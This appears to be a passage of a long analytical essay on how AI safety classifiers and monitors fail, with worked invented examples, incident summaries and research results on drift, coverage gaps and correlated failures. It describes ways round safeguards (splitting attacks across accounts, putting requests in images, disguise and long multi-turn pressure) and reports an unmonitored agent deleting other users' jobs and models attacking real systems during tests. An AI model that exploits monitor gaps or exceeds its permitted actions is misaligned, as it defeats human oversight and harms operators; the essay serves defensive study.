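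In Anthropic's tests, the second stage reduced false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives. In those cases, a first stage that caught 95% would leave less than 48% after the second, so the first stage's rate alone would badly overstate how much reaches a human. thezvi argues that the losses matter less if they are roughly random, because a model that misbehaves repeatedly would still get caught, and more if they follow a pattern that a model could exploit. The factor of 185 measures only false positives, so it doesn't show whether the losses are random or exploitable.

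The chain also depends on how much traffic enters it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review of the report on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists the sampling rates. One monitor covers every output with extended reasoning from the software that staff most often use to run agents. A second monitor, which also reads the prompts, covers 25% of potentially impactful actions from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. If the first monitor does not also cover that last group, even a perfect classifier would detect only 0.2% of the harmful sessions in it. If a model did something harmful in 100 such sessions, and Anthropic sampled each one independently, the second monitor would have an 18% chance of reading at least one.

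Review capacity can also keep the number of interventions constant when the classifier's detection rate changes. Suppose reviewers on the invented service have time for 2,000 flags a week and pick them at random from the first classifier's flags. They would review 2,000 flags whether the detection rate was 95% or 80%, but they would find 975 harmful conversations at 95% and 889 at 80%.

### Repeated flags on one account

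Many harmful projects take more than one attempt, which gives the classifier several chances to catch the same person. Suppose that the invented service closes an account after three flags and that a user makes five harmful attempts. If the attempts are independent and the detection rate is *d*, the probability of at least three flags is

10*d*³(1 − *d*)² + 5*d*⁴(1 − *d*) + *d*⁵

The three terms are the probabilities of exactly three, four and five flags. The table gives the result for three detection rates. It also gives the chance that the account closes before any attempt gets through, and the average number of misses if the user keeps trying until the third flag.

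| Detection rate | At least three flags in five attempts | First three attempts all flagged | Average misses before the third flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% | 85.7% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 94.2% | 51.2% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 12.5% | 3.00 |

When the detection rate falls from 95% to 80%, misses on individual conversations quadruple, but under a rule based on repeated flags, the share of harmful accounts that stay open rises fiftyfold, from 0.12% to 5.8%. The service still closes 94.2% of these accounts, but the chance of closing one before the user gets anything past the classifier falls from about six in seven to about one in two. That chance matters more than whether the account eventually closes when a single answer is enough to cause harm.

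Repeated attempts also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, this would mean the safeguards stop 93.3% of them. If a service flagged every stopped attempt and closed the account at the third flag, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 50% to about 19%, as long as the attacker could not open another account. An attacker who makes one attempt from each of five accounts never reaches three flags on any of them.

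Assuming independence is also generous, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other, so a classifier that misses the first is more likely to miss the second. In the earlier example with an overall detection rate of 95%, suppose that a tenth of the harmful users always disguise their requests and the rest never do. The service then closes 81% of the disguised users' accounts and nearly all the others. Overall, 1.9% of harmful accounts stay open, 16 times as many as with a uniform detection rate of 95%. In the extreme case, a classifier with a detection rate of 80% could flag four in five harmful users every time and never flag the others. The three-flag rule would then close 80% of the accounts instead of 94.2%.

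The rule also affects harmless users. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, someone who has 1,000 harmless conversations has an 8% chance of collecting three false flags. At 0.115%, the higher rate that concealed the drop in detection, the chance would be 11%. A developer can protect heavy users by counting only recent flags, but a patient attacker could then wait for old flags to expire.

Account-level checks can catch misuse that no single flag would. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because it has seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or API key against that customer. It caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

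### Fewer flags, fewer labels

Interventions also supply much of the data developers use to improve a classifier. Reviewers label flagged conversations harmful or harmless, and these labels go into the next round of training. Unflagged conversations usually get no label. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. Banks have it too, because they learn whether the people they lent to repaid the money but not whether the people they turned down would have.

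Suppose detection on the invented service fell to 80% because of one new jailbreak technique, used in 1,667 of the 10,000 harmful conversations. The classifier catches only 5% of those but still catches 95% of the rest, so it flags 83 conversations that use the new technique and 7,917 that don't. The new technique accounts for 79% of all misses but only 1% of the harmful conversations that reviewers see.

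If a developer used these 8,000 labelled conversations as a test set, the deployed classifier would catch every one, because the set contains only conversations it had flagged. A retrained classifier with the same strengths and weaknesses would score 94% on them, although its detection rate on live traffic would still be 80%. The better the new technique evades the classifier, the fewer examples of it reach the next training set. At a detection rate of 1% instead of 5%, reviewers would see about 17 examples a week.

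The 83 examples still have some value, because an attentive reviewer might notice that they share an unfamiliar technique, and a developer could write more examples of the same kind. The problem is greatest when the new cases look like isolated oddities or the classifier catches none of them.

Bans produce the same kind of selection. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for violating the cyber-related parts of its usage policy, and used this and other analyses to update its classifiers and extend its probes to more high-risk behaviour. The accounts show how detected attackers worked, but not how many others went undetected or whether those others worked differently.

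Developers can also get labels from sources that do not depend on the deployed classifier. Anthropic's (2026) page on its Responsible Scaling Policy, last updated in May, still includes an October 2024 plan to update classifiers with data from later monitoring, incident response, paid bug reports and attacks by internal and external testers. A reported jailbreak is by definition something the safeguards missed. But the plan also includes a two-stage check in which an advanced model labels only what a simpler model has flagged, so labels from this check have the same kind of gap.

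### Eleven months without flags

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a large group of users who produced no recorded flags. These contractors worked on the company's human feedback platforms, where people converse with models and rate the answers to produce training data, and their traffic ran without biological-weapons classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges in that time.

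The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so nothing reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic says that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer, who is paid to try to get harmful answers.

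After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check the contractors' side of the conversations for harmful biological content. According to ai.rud.is, the check covered only retained transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with potential dual use but no clearly concerning misuse.

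The check is reasonable evidence against widespread misuse, but weaker evidence against a few serious cases. If the scan had an 80% chance of catching each such transcript, it would miss all three of three less than 1% of the time, but it would miss a single one 20% of the time. The red-teaming transcripts are a further weakness, because Anthropic thought an attacker could have used a red-teaming role as cover, and staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged transcripts in that group (8%). Finding nothing in those 30 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with as many as 34 concerning transcripts among the 378.

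Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it believes that meaningful help with a weapon takes sustained interaction. thezvi agrees that sustained use is more dangerous but doubts that short exchanges are safe, since an attacker might be stuck on one problem that a single answer could solve. Anthropic's February report rated the risk as very low without considering the feedback platforms, and its August report raised the rating to low. Anthropic also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other similar gaps exist.

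This was a gap in coverage, not classifier drift, so a labelled test of the classifier would not have revealed it. The effect on harmful cases is the same as a detection rate of zero for that part of the traffic. If a tenth of conversations on the invented service bypassed the classifier and were as likely to be harmful as the rest, the effective detection rate would be 85.5%, with 1,450 misses instead of 500. If the bypass began after launch, interventions would fall by 10%, to 17,541. On the feedback platforms, the bypass began when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, so there was no earlier count to compare with.

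A count of flags for each platform could still have exposed the fault. Any working classifier makes some false positives, and a rate of one in a million would produce about 133 of them on 133 million harmless exchanges. Red-teamers were also sending harmful requests, which the classifier should have flagged. A count of zero therefore almost certainly meant that the classifier was off or that nobody was recording its flags. Although an intervention count is a poor measure of drift, it can reveal this kind of failure, but only if someone compares it with each platform's traffic and expects it to be above zero.

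An intervention rate of zero is sometimes intentional, which makes accidental zeros easier to overlook. In a plan for its safeguards, Anthropic says that it allows some users to access models whose output these classifiers do not restrict, so a platform with no blocks could be deliberately exempt. Separate settings for blocking and logging would have let Anthropic exempt the contractors from interruptions and still see what the classifier would have flagged.

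The same Risk Report describes two other failures that Anthropic discovered without any flag. In one, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including the highly capable Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. In the other, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted many other jobs. According to ai.rud.is, the company noticed because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but there is no monitoring record to confirm this.

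A zero in published misuse figures is open to the same doubt. The cyber cases in Anthropic's (2026) September threat intelligence report involve its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involves Fable or Mythos. Stronger safeguards and restricted access could explain this, but so could undetected misuse.

A search after the fact can also have gaps in coverage. Anthropic (2026) looked for cases in which Claude had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The AI agent that selected those transcripts had missed a set in which the model also had access. Anthropic discovered that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it. It then widened the search to about 481 million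 transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that the company has extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

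## How classifier misses and model failures multiply

A harmful conversation that the classifier misses ends in harm only if the main model then gives a harmful answer. Harm here means that such an answer reaches the user, whatever the user does with it. If every flag stops the answer, the share of harmful cases that end in harm, or residual harm rate, is

residual harm rate = miss rate × probability that the model fails on a missed case

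The formula is exact because the probability that two events both happen equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, whether or not the events are independent.

The classifier on the invented chat service misses 500 of the 10,000 harmful conversations each week. If the main model fails on 10% of those, 50 conversations a week end in harm.

| Invented example, one week | Detection rate | Model failure rate on missed cases | Misses | Harmful outcomes | Residual harm rate |
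|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 95% | 10% | 500 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Detection falls | 80% | 10% | 2,000 | 200 | 2% |
| Model failure doubles | 95% | 20% | 500 | 100 | 1% |
| Both | 80% | 20% | 2,000 | 400 | 4% |

When detection falls to 80%, misses quadruple, and so does harm. If the model's failure rate also doubles, harm doubles again. Separately, the two changes would add 150 and 50 harmful outcomes a week, but together they add 350. The 150 beyond the sum of the separate effects come from conversations that the old classifier would have flagged and the old model would have refused, so restoring either layer would prevent them.

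A small loss of detection causes a larger relative increase in harm when the classifier was already very good. At a model failure rate of 10%, each percentage point of detection lost adds ten harmful outcomes a week. This raises the total by 5% if the classifier had been catching 80% of harmful conversations, and doubles it if the classifier had been catching 99%.

### The failure rate on missed cases

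Developers usually know their model's average failure rate on a set of harmful test requests, but they rarely know how often it fails on the cases the classifier misses. Using the average in the formula assumes that the two layers fail independently, so that the missed cases are no harder for the model than the others. If the model failed on 10% of all harmful conversations but on 30% of the missed ones, the invented service would start with 150 harmful outcomes a week instead of 50. The missed cases could easily be harder, since wording that disguises a request from the classifier may also disguise it from the model.

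An average over ordinary traffic is even less suitable. OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy without other safeguards. The remaining 0.0466% is a share of all outputs, most of which answer harmless requests. The model's failure rate on requests for harassing content depends on how common those requests are, which the published figure doesn't show. If they made up 0.1% of all requests and accounted for all the violations, the model would be failing on about 47% of them, compared with about 5% if they made up 1%.

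For an output classifier, it is easier to take the two layers in the opposite order:

residual harm rate = model failure rate × probability that the classifier misses a model failure

The product is the same, but the classifier's rate now refers only to harmful answers. When the model refuses, the output classifier has no harmful answer to catch. A developer who tests the classifier on harmful requests, many of which the model refuses, therefore learns little about how often it would stop a harmful answer.

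The model's failure rate also depends on the product it runs in. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the Claude.ai system prompt than through the API with no system prompt. A business that builds on the API therefore can't assume that its product has the same failure rate as Claude.ai.

### Interventions that only partly work

The calculation so far assumes that every flag prevents harm, but a helpline banner, a handover to another model or a block halfway through an answer can leave much of the risk in place.

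Let *N* be the number of harmful cases, *f* the model failure rate, *r* the detection rate and *e* the share of harm that an intervention prevents in flagged cases. If *f* is the same for flagged and missed cases, harm comes from two groups:

missed cases: *N* × (1 − *r*) × *f*

flagged cases where the intervention fails: *N* × *r* × *f* × (1 − *e*)

Adding them gives

harm = *N* × *f* × (1 − *r* × *e*)

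On the invented service, with *e* at 90%, missed cases lead to 50 harmful outcomes a week and flagged cases lead to 95, for a total of 145. When detection falls to 80%, missed cases lead to 200 and flagged cases to 80, for a total of 280. The total roughly doubles, while harmful outcomes from missed cases quadruple.

| Harm prevented by an intervention (*e*) | Harmful outcomes at 95% detection | Harmful outcomes at 80% detection | Ratio |
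|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 200 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 59.5 | 208 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 145 | 280 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 525 | 600 | 1.1 |
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

When interventions sometimes fail, there is more harm before any drift occurs, so the same loss of detection raises harm by a smaller proportion. The absolute increase is also slightly smaller, because the missing flags would not have prevented all the harm. A low ratio of harm after drift to harm before it therefore doesn't show that a system is robust. At an effectiveness of 50%, drift raises harm by only 14%, but harm before drift was already more than ten times what it would be with perfect interventions.

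The formula also shows whether improving detection or interventions would help more. At 95% detection and 90% effectiveness, perfect interventions would prevent another 95 harmful outcomes a week, while perfect detection would prevent only another 45. After detection has fallen to 80%, perfect interventions would prevent another 80 and perfect detection another 180.

Published figures for *e* are scarce. *EMBGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for robots and other embodied agents, describes a way to measure something close to it. A guardrail, here a classifier plus the response it triggers, checks an agent's risky proposed action and identifies the hazard. The agent then proposes another action, and the researchers count how often the new action matches the correct way to reduce the risk. They report results separately for cases where the guardrail identified both the hazard and the type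 of risk correctly and cases where it got one or both wrong. This helps because a guardrail can be right to flag an action but give the wrong reason, which can lead the agent to a useless remedy.

The closest evidence on handovers between models comes from a test in which Anthropic had newer models continue real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. A model that takes over a flagged conversation also inherits earlier answers and tends to stay consistent with them. Anthropic did not test actual handovers, so the figures suggest only that the choice of receiving model could matter a great deal.

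Account bans fail in a different way, because a banned user can return. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also disable that person's other accounts and take steps to detect new ones. Without these measures, a ban would prevent only the harm the user would have done through that one account.

### How a cautious model hides a failing classifier

If the main model refuses almost every harmful request on its own, a classifier can deteriorate badly without visible damage. Suppose the model on the invented service fails on only 0.1% of the harmful requests the classifier misses. The service then has one harmful outcome every two weeks at 95% detection and two a week at 80%. Even with the classifier switched off, it would have only ten a week among 10 million conversations. A developer who watches only harmful outcomes would have little reason to check the classifier.

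The developer then installs a new model that fails on 10% of missed cases. Based on the launch detection rate of 95%, the developer would expect 50 harmful outcomes a week, but there are 200. The other 150 would not have occurred with the original classifier, but the new model looks like the only cause because harm rose a hundredfold on the day of the update.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) show in *0%, 45%, or 99%* how large this masking effect can be. They sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests both as text and as pictures of the text. WildGuard blocked all 100 text requests and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81, but neither guardrail blocked any of the pictures because both receive only text.

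The two text-only guardrails detected none of the picture attacks, but the effect on safety depended on the model. Qwen3-VL-8B refused most of the requests by itself, and only 4% of the attacks succeeded with either guardrail in place, compared with 6% with no guardrail. Pixtral-12B usually answered them, and 59% and 61% of the attacks succeeded with the two text-only guardrails, compared with 60% with no guardrail. A third guardrail, which could read images, reduced Pixtral's rate to 2%. Only the results for Pixtral made the text-only guardrails' failure obvious.

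The two guardrails also blocked none of 200 harmless requests sent as pictures. They had this gap in image coverage from the start, as with the contractor traffic at Anthropic, so the experiment shows masking but not drift.

Some model updates in real products raise the failure rate. In OpenAI's pre-launch tests, GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm and prohibited sexual content. OpenAI relies on additional safeguards in ChatGPT to reduce the risk from sexual content, so their current detection rate matters more than it did under the previous model. For self-harm, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments and planned to investigate why these results differed from those of its other tests. The online result is reassuring, but serious cases are rare in ordinary traffic, so a modest increase could be hard to detect.

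### Which layer produced the refusal

A test that counts only the whole system's refusals can't reveal masking, because a refusal by the model and a block by the guardrail both count as a success. Zhang and colleagues counted the two separately. Their guardrails replace the model's answer with a fixed message, so the researchers could find every block by searching for that exact message. Another AI model then judged which of the remaining answers were refusals. No request appears in both counts, because the main model never receives a blocked request. The guardrail's share is its blocks divided by the total of both counts.

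They applied this method to WildGuard with two models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, and 100 harmful requests per test. The guardrail's share differed enormously between three settings:

| What the guardrail reads | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
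| The original request, before the attacker disguised it | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can cause the fall to 0% by moving the request into an image. The rise to 99% comes from the tester giving the guardrail the original request while the model receives the disguised one. No deployed guardrail could have access to the original. With the original request, WildGuard cut the attack success rate to 1%, compared with 25% to 48% with the disguised one.

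Even a careful tester could make this mistake, because the reference software used a single field for the prompt and had no way to distinguish the original request from the disguised one. Zhang and colleagues examined four other test programs and a benchmark, and found that some could easily lead to the same mistake. They found no other published result that it had inflated.

The share also depends on the order of the layers. A guardrail that checks requests first is credited with every request it blocks, including those the model would have refused anyway. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 disguised requests, but it reduced harmful answers by only 9 to 20 per 100 requests compared with the same model without it. The other blocks prevented no harmful answers, though they would have if the model had been less cautious.

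The published counts also allow a rough test of the assumption that the guardrail and the model fail independently. If they do, the expected rate of harmful answers is the guardrail's miss rate multiplied by the model's failure rate without a guardrail.

| Model and type of disguise | Guardrail misses | Harmful answers without guardrail | Expected with guardrail | Observed with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
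| InternVL3-8B, computer code | 72 | 57 | 41 | 48 |
| InternVL3-8B, formal logic | 70 | 39 | 27 | 25 |
| Pixtral-12B, computer code | 72 | 60 | 43 | 44 |
| Pixtral-12B, formal logic | 70 | 51 | 36 | 31 |

If classifier misses and model failures were independent, the expected total across the four tests would be 147 harmful answers, and there were 148. With 100 requests in each test, the differences between expected and actual counts in individual tests are small enough to be chance. However, every request within a test had the same kind of disguise, whereas live traffic mixes easy and hard cases, so the independence assumption could still fail badly in a real product.

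Refusals are not an exact measure of safety either. In three of the four tests, the blocks, refusals and harmful answers add up to more than 100, so the AI judges must have labelled some answers as both refusals and harmful. Zhang and colleagues stress that their share describes what produced the refusals, not how much harm the guardrail prevented.

### Long conversations

Conversation length can raise both factors in the formula. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI also said that some content had escaped blocking, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity.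 It gave no rates for either problem and did not say whether they tended to occur in the same conversations.

The model and the classifier may both become more likely to fail as a conversation goes on. The model's earlier answers stay in the conversation, and once it has made a concession it may continue in the same direction. A classifier that checks only the latest message may miss the harm because a follow-up question can look innocent by itself, while one that reads the whole conversation has to find the harmful part in a growing amount of text.

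Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured how often models fail as a conversation continues. They tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building a weapon. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and the classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every message safe or unsafe. The first answer was safe in 85% to 100% of conversations, the sixth in 38% to 61%, and the fifty-first in 15% to 44%.

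As the conversations went on, Llama Guard generally labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe, while the model's answers kept getting worse. It labelled many of the early messages unsafe, but later passed about half or more as safe. An input classifier that checked each message separately would therefore probably have flagged fewer messages just as the model became more likely to fail. Salmani and Lewis caution that a message labelled safe may still pursue the harmful aim indirectly. They used only two requests and one automated judge, so their percentages shouldn't be taken as typical of real conversations.

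The invented service shows how this can affect the total. As before, the classifier catches 95% of short harmful conversations and 60% of long ones. Suppose the model fails on 8% of the short ones and 48% of the long ones, whether or not the classifier flags them.

| Invented example, one week | 5% of harmful conversations are long | 40% are long |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's miss rate | 6.75% | 19% |
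| Model's average failure rate | 10% | 24% |
| Harmful outcomes | 134 | 792 |

Harm rises almost sixfold although neither layer has changed. Multiplying the two averages would underestimate the harm, giving only 68 and 456 harmful outcomes, because the classifier's misses are concentrated in long conversations, where the model also fails most.

A model can fail early in a conversation. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models on three-turn conversations with users who had said they intended to treat themselves. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe answer, 61.4% later contained an unsafe one, and in most of these the second answer was already unsafe. The rate ranged from 24.4% to 96.2% across models. About a fifth of the conversations with an unsafe second answer had a safe third one, but by then the user already had the unsafe guidance. *SafeMT* (2025) also found more harmful answers in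 longer dialogues about images, particularly after the model itself had described a sensitive image.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports tests of 15 proprietary models without product safeguards. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time with single prompts and 7.89% to 88.30% over multiple turns, though all three Amazon Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. Chang, who heads AI threat research at Cisco, told Help Net Security that guardrails reduce risk but the base model "sets the floor" for any production system. In the formula, this floor corresponds to a detection rate of zero, where harm depends entirely on the model.

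Classifiers also vary. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports an AUC of only 0.695 for Llama Guard 3 on human-written conversations, compared with 0.997 for Qwen3Guard. Some combinations of model and classifier may therefore lose little safety over a long conversation, while others may lose it in both layers.

Developers have since reported improvements in their models. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 86% in multi-turn scenarios about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1, even though Opus 4.1 had scored 97.2% on single messages with a clear risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the company's latest models maintained over 95% reliability in long conversations about self-harm and suicide selected as likely to cause failures. It also estimates that responses on this subject that fell short of OpenAI's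 standards became 65% less frequent as the company introduced a new model and additional safeguards.

That estimate may not apply to the conversations OpenAI's classifiers miss. OpenAI says such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its detection system must accept false positives to find a useful share of them. The residual harm rate depends on how the model behaves in the missed conversations, but the estimate may rely mainly on those the system detected.

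OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a further improvement, with safe responses in difficult long conversations improving by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI does not give the rates before and after, so a relative improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10%. If the classifier is the same in both cases and its misses are independent of the model's failures, the first would result in four times as much harm as the second.

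### From drift to harm in a deployed product

No published study appears to trace how a fall in a classifier's detection rate affects a deployed product, including the model's answers to the newly missed cases and the resulting harm. Piet and colleagues measured how a detector's miss rate rose over ten months, but not how a deployed model responded to the jailbreaks the detector missed. Zhang and colleagues tested the two layers together, but on standard sets of requests and not over time. Conley and Chang tested models at a single point in time, without their product safeguards. OpenAI's production estimates cover changes in ChatGPT's responses but don't include detection rates.

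The closest evidence from actual use comes from OpenAI, which gave a limited group of its staff access to a model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. Monitoring revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. This shows that a model can fail at a different rate in use than in tests, and that monitoring can catch the difference. It doesn't show what would have happened if the monitoring had deteriorated at the same time.

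## Why layers fail on the same cases

If two layers tend to fail on the same cases, multiplying their average failure rates underestimates the harm. The error grows as the failures overlap more.

### The correlation formula

The failure correlation, φ (phi), measures how much two layers' failures overlap. Each layer has a column with an entry for every harmful case, which is 1 if the layer would let the case through and 0 if it would stop it. φ is the ordinary correlation between the two columns. It is zero if the layers fail independently and positive if they tend to fail on the same cases.

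A joint miss is a harmful case that every layer under discussion lets through. If the failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the covariance of the two columns is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, and each column has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose φ is 0.3 on the invented chat service, where the classifier misses 5% of harmful conversations. The model's failure rate of 10% now applies to all harmful conversations, as it would on a developer's test set, and not only to the missed ones. The joint miss rate is

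0.05 × 0.10 + 0.3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.0246,

or 2.46% instead of 0.5%. That means 246 harmful outcomes a week instead of 50. The model fails on 49% of the conversations that the classifier misses and on only 8% of those it flags, although its average is still 10%.

| Invented example, one week | Classifier miss rate | Model failure rate | Harmful outcomes, φ = 0 | Harmful outcomes, φ = 0.3 |
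|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 10% | 50 | 246 |
| Detection falls | 20% | 10% | 200 | 560 |
| Model failure doubles | 5% | 20% | 100 | 362 |
| Both | 20% | 20% | 400 | 880 |

Correlation raises harm in every row but reduces the factor by which it grows. When both layers get worse, harm rises eightfold if they are independent and about 3.6-fold if φ is 0.3, because the correlated layers start from a much higher level of harm. The absolute increase is still larger with correlation: 634 extra harmful outcomes a week, compared with 350.

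If the two failure rates differ, φ cannot reach 1, because joint misses cannot outnumber the failures of the better layer. When p₁ is the smaller rate, the upper limit is

φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) ÷ (p₂(1 − p₁)))

For rates of 5% and 10%, the limit on φ is about 0.69. At that value, the model fails on all 500 missed conversations and prevents no harm beyond what the classifier already prevents. When both rates are 20%, the limit is 1, so a φ of 0.3 indicates a weaker overlap than it does at 5% and 10%. Comparing pairs of layers therefore requires both φ and its limit.

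The table also assumes that φ stays at 0.3 while the classifier drifts, which may not hold. When detection falls to 80%, the classifier misses 1,500 conversations that it used to flag. If those are a random sample of the flagged conversations, the model fails on 8% of them, total harm rises to 365 instead of the table's 560, and φ falls to 0.14. If they include every flagged conversation on which the model would have failed, harm rises to 1,000. The size of the drop in detection doesn't show which of these happens.

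### Software written independently

Engineers faced this problem decades before anyone put classifiers around language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions side by side and uses the majority output. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that premise in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with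 those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and each of the other 21 succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But on some inputs eight versions failed together. If the versions had failed independently, each on 1% of inputs (more than any of them did), the chance of seeing even one such input in a million would have been about 1 in 5,300. The experiment rejected a model based on independence at the 99% confidence level, according to its conclusion as quoted on Ganssle's blog.

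Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They had AI coding agents write 48 versions of the same interceptor program, ran a million random tests, and again found many shared failures. They traced many of these to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

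### Difficulty alone can cause correlation

Programmers who never communicate can still produce correlated failures. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why with a simple model. Imagine everyone who might write the program, and let θ(*x*) be the share of them whose version would fail on input *x*. If two programmers are a random draw from this population, the probability that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

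joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is how often the versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. So when some inputs are harder than others, the versions fail together more often than independent ones would, even though the programmers worked separately.

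The same calculation applies to safety layers. Suppose that two classifiers each miss 1% of nine-tenths of the harmful cases and 41% of the remaining tenth, and that their errors are independent within each group. Each misses 5% overall. Together they miss

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 0.0169,

or 1.69% of all harmful cases, compared with 0.25% if every case were equally hard. The correlation works out at 0.30, the value in the running example, and it comes entirely from a group of hard cases.

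Conversation length had this effect in the earlier invented example because both the classifier and the model did worse on long conversations. When 5% of harmful conversations were long, φ was only 0.09, but harm was twice what the averages predicted. When 40% were long, φ was 0.20. When failures are rare, the product of the two failure rates is so small that the joint failures added by even a weak correlation can exceed it.

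Eckhardt and Lee's result may also explain why the guardrail and the models in Zhang and colleagues' tests failed together about as often as independence predicts. The requests within each test used the same kind of disguise, so they may not have differed much in difficulty.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods, and found that diverse methods make simultaneous failure less likely. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

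joint failure rate = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

When two layers are good at different kinds of case, the covariance between their miss rates can be negative, and together they then miss fewer cases than independent layers would. Suppose one layer misses 1% of disguised cases and 19% of plainly worded ones, another does the reverse, and the two kinds of case are equally common. Each layer misses 10% overall, but together they miss only 0.19%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

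These models explain overlap but don't predict its size for a given product. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the Eckhardt–Lee model as essentially conceptual, because the variance the model depends on is difficult to estimate. The alternative is to run several layers on the same cases and count the joint misses.

### Rules and model judges on the same actions

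Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tests the checks that a coding agent's actions must pass before they take effect. The test set has 1,119 labeled actions, such as shell commands and database operations. Yang counts misses on the 560 actions labeled as ones to block.

One layer is a set of 174 rules, each a text pattern that matches dangerous commands. The other four are AI judges, chat models instructed to assess the action. They are GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Every layer can allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a human for review. The judges did not see the human-written description accompanying each action, because it often revealed the answer.

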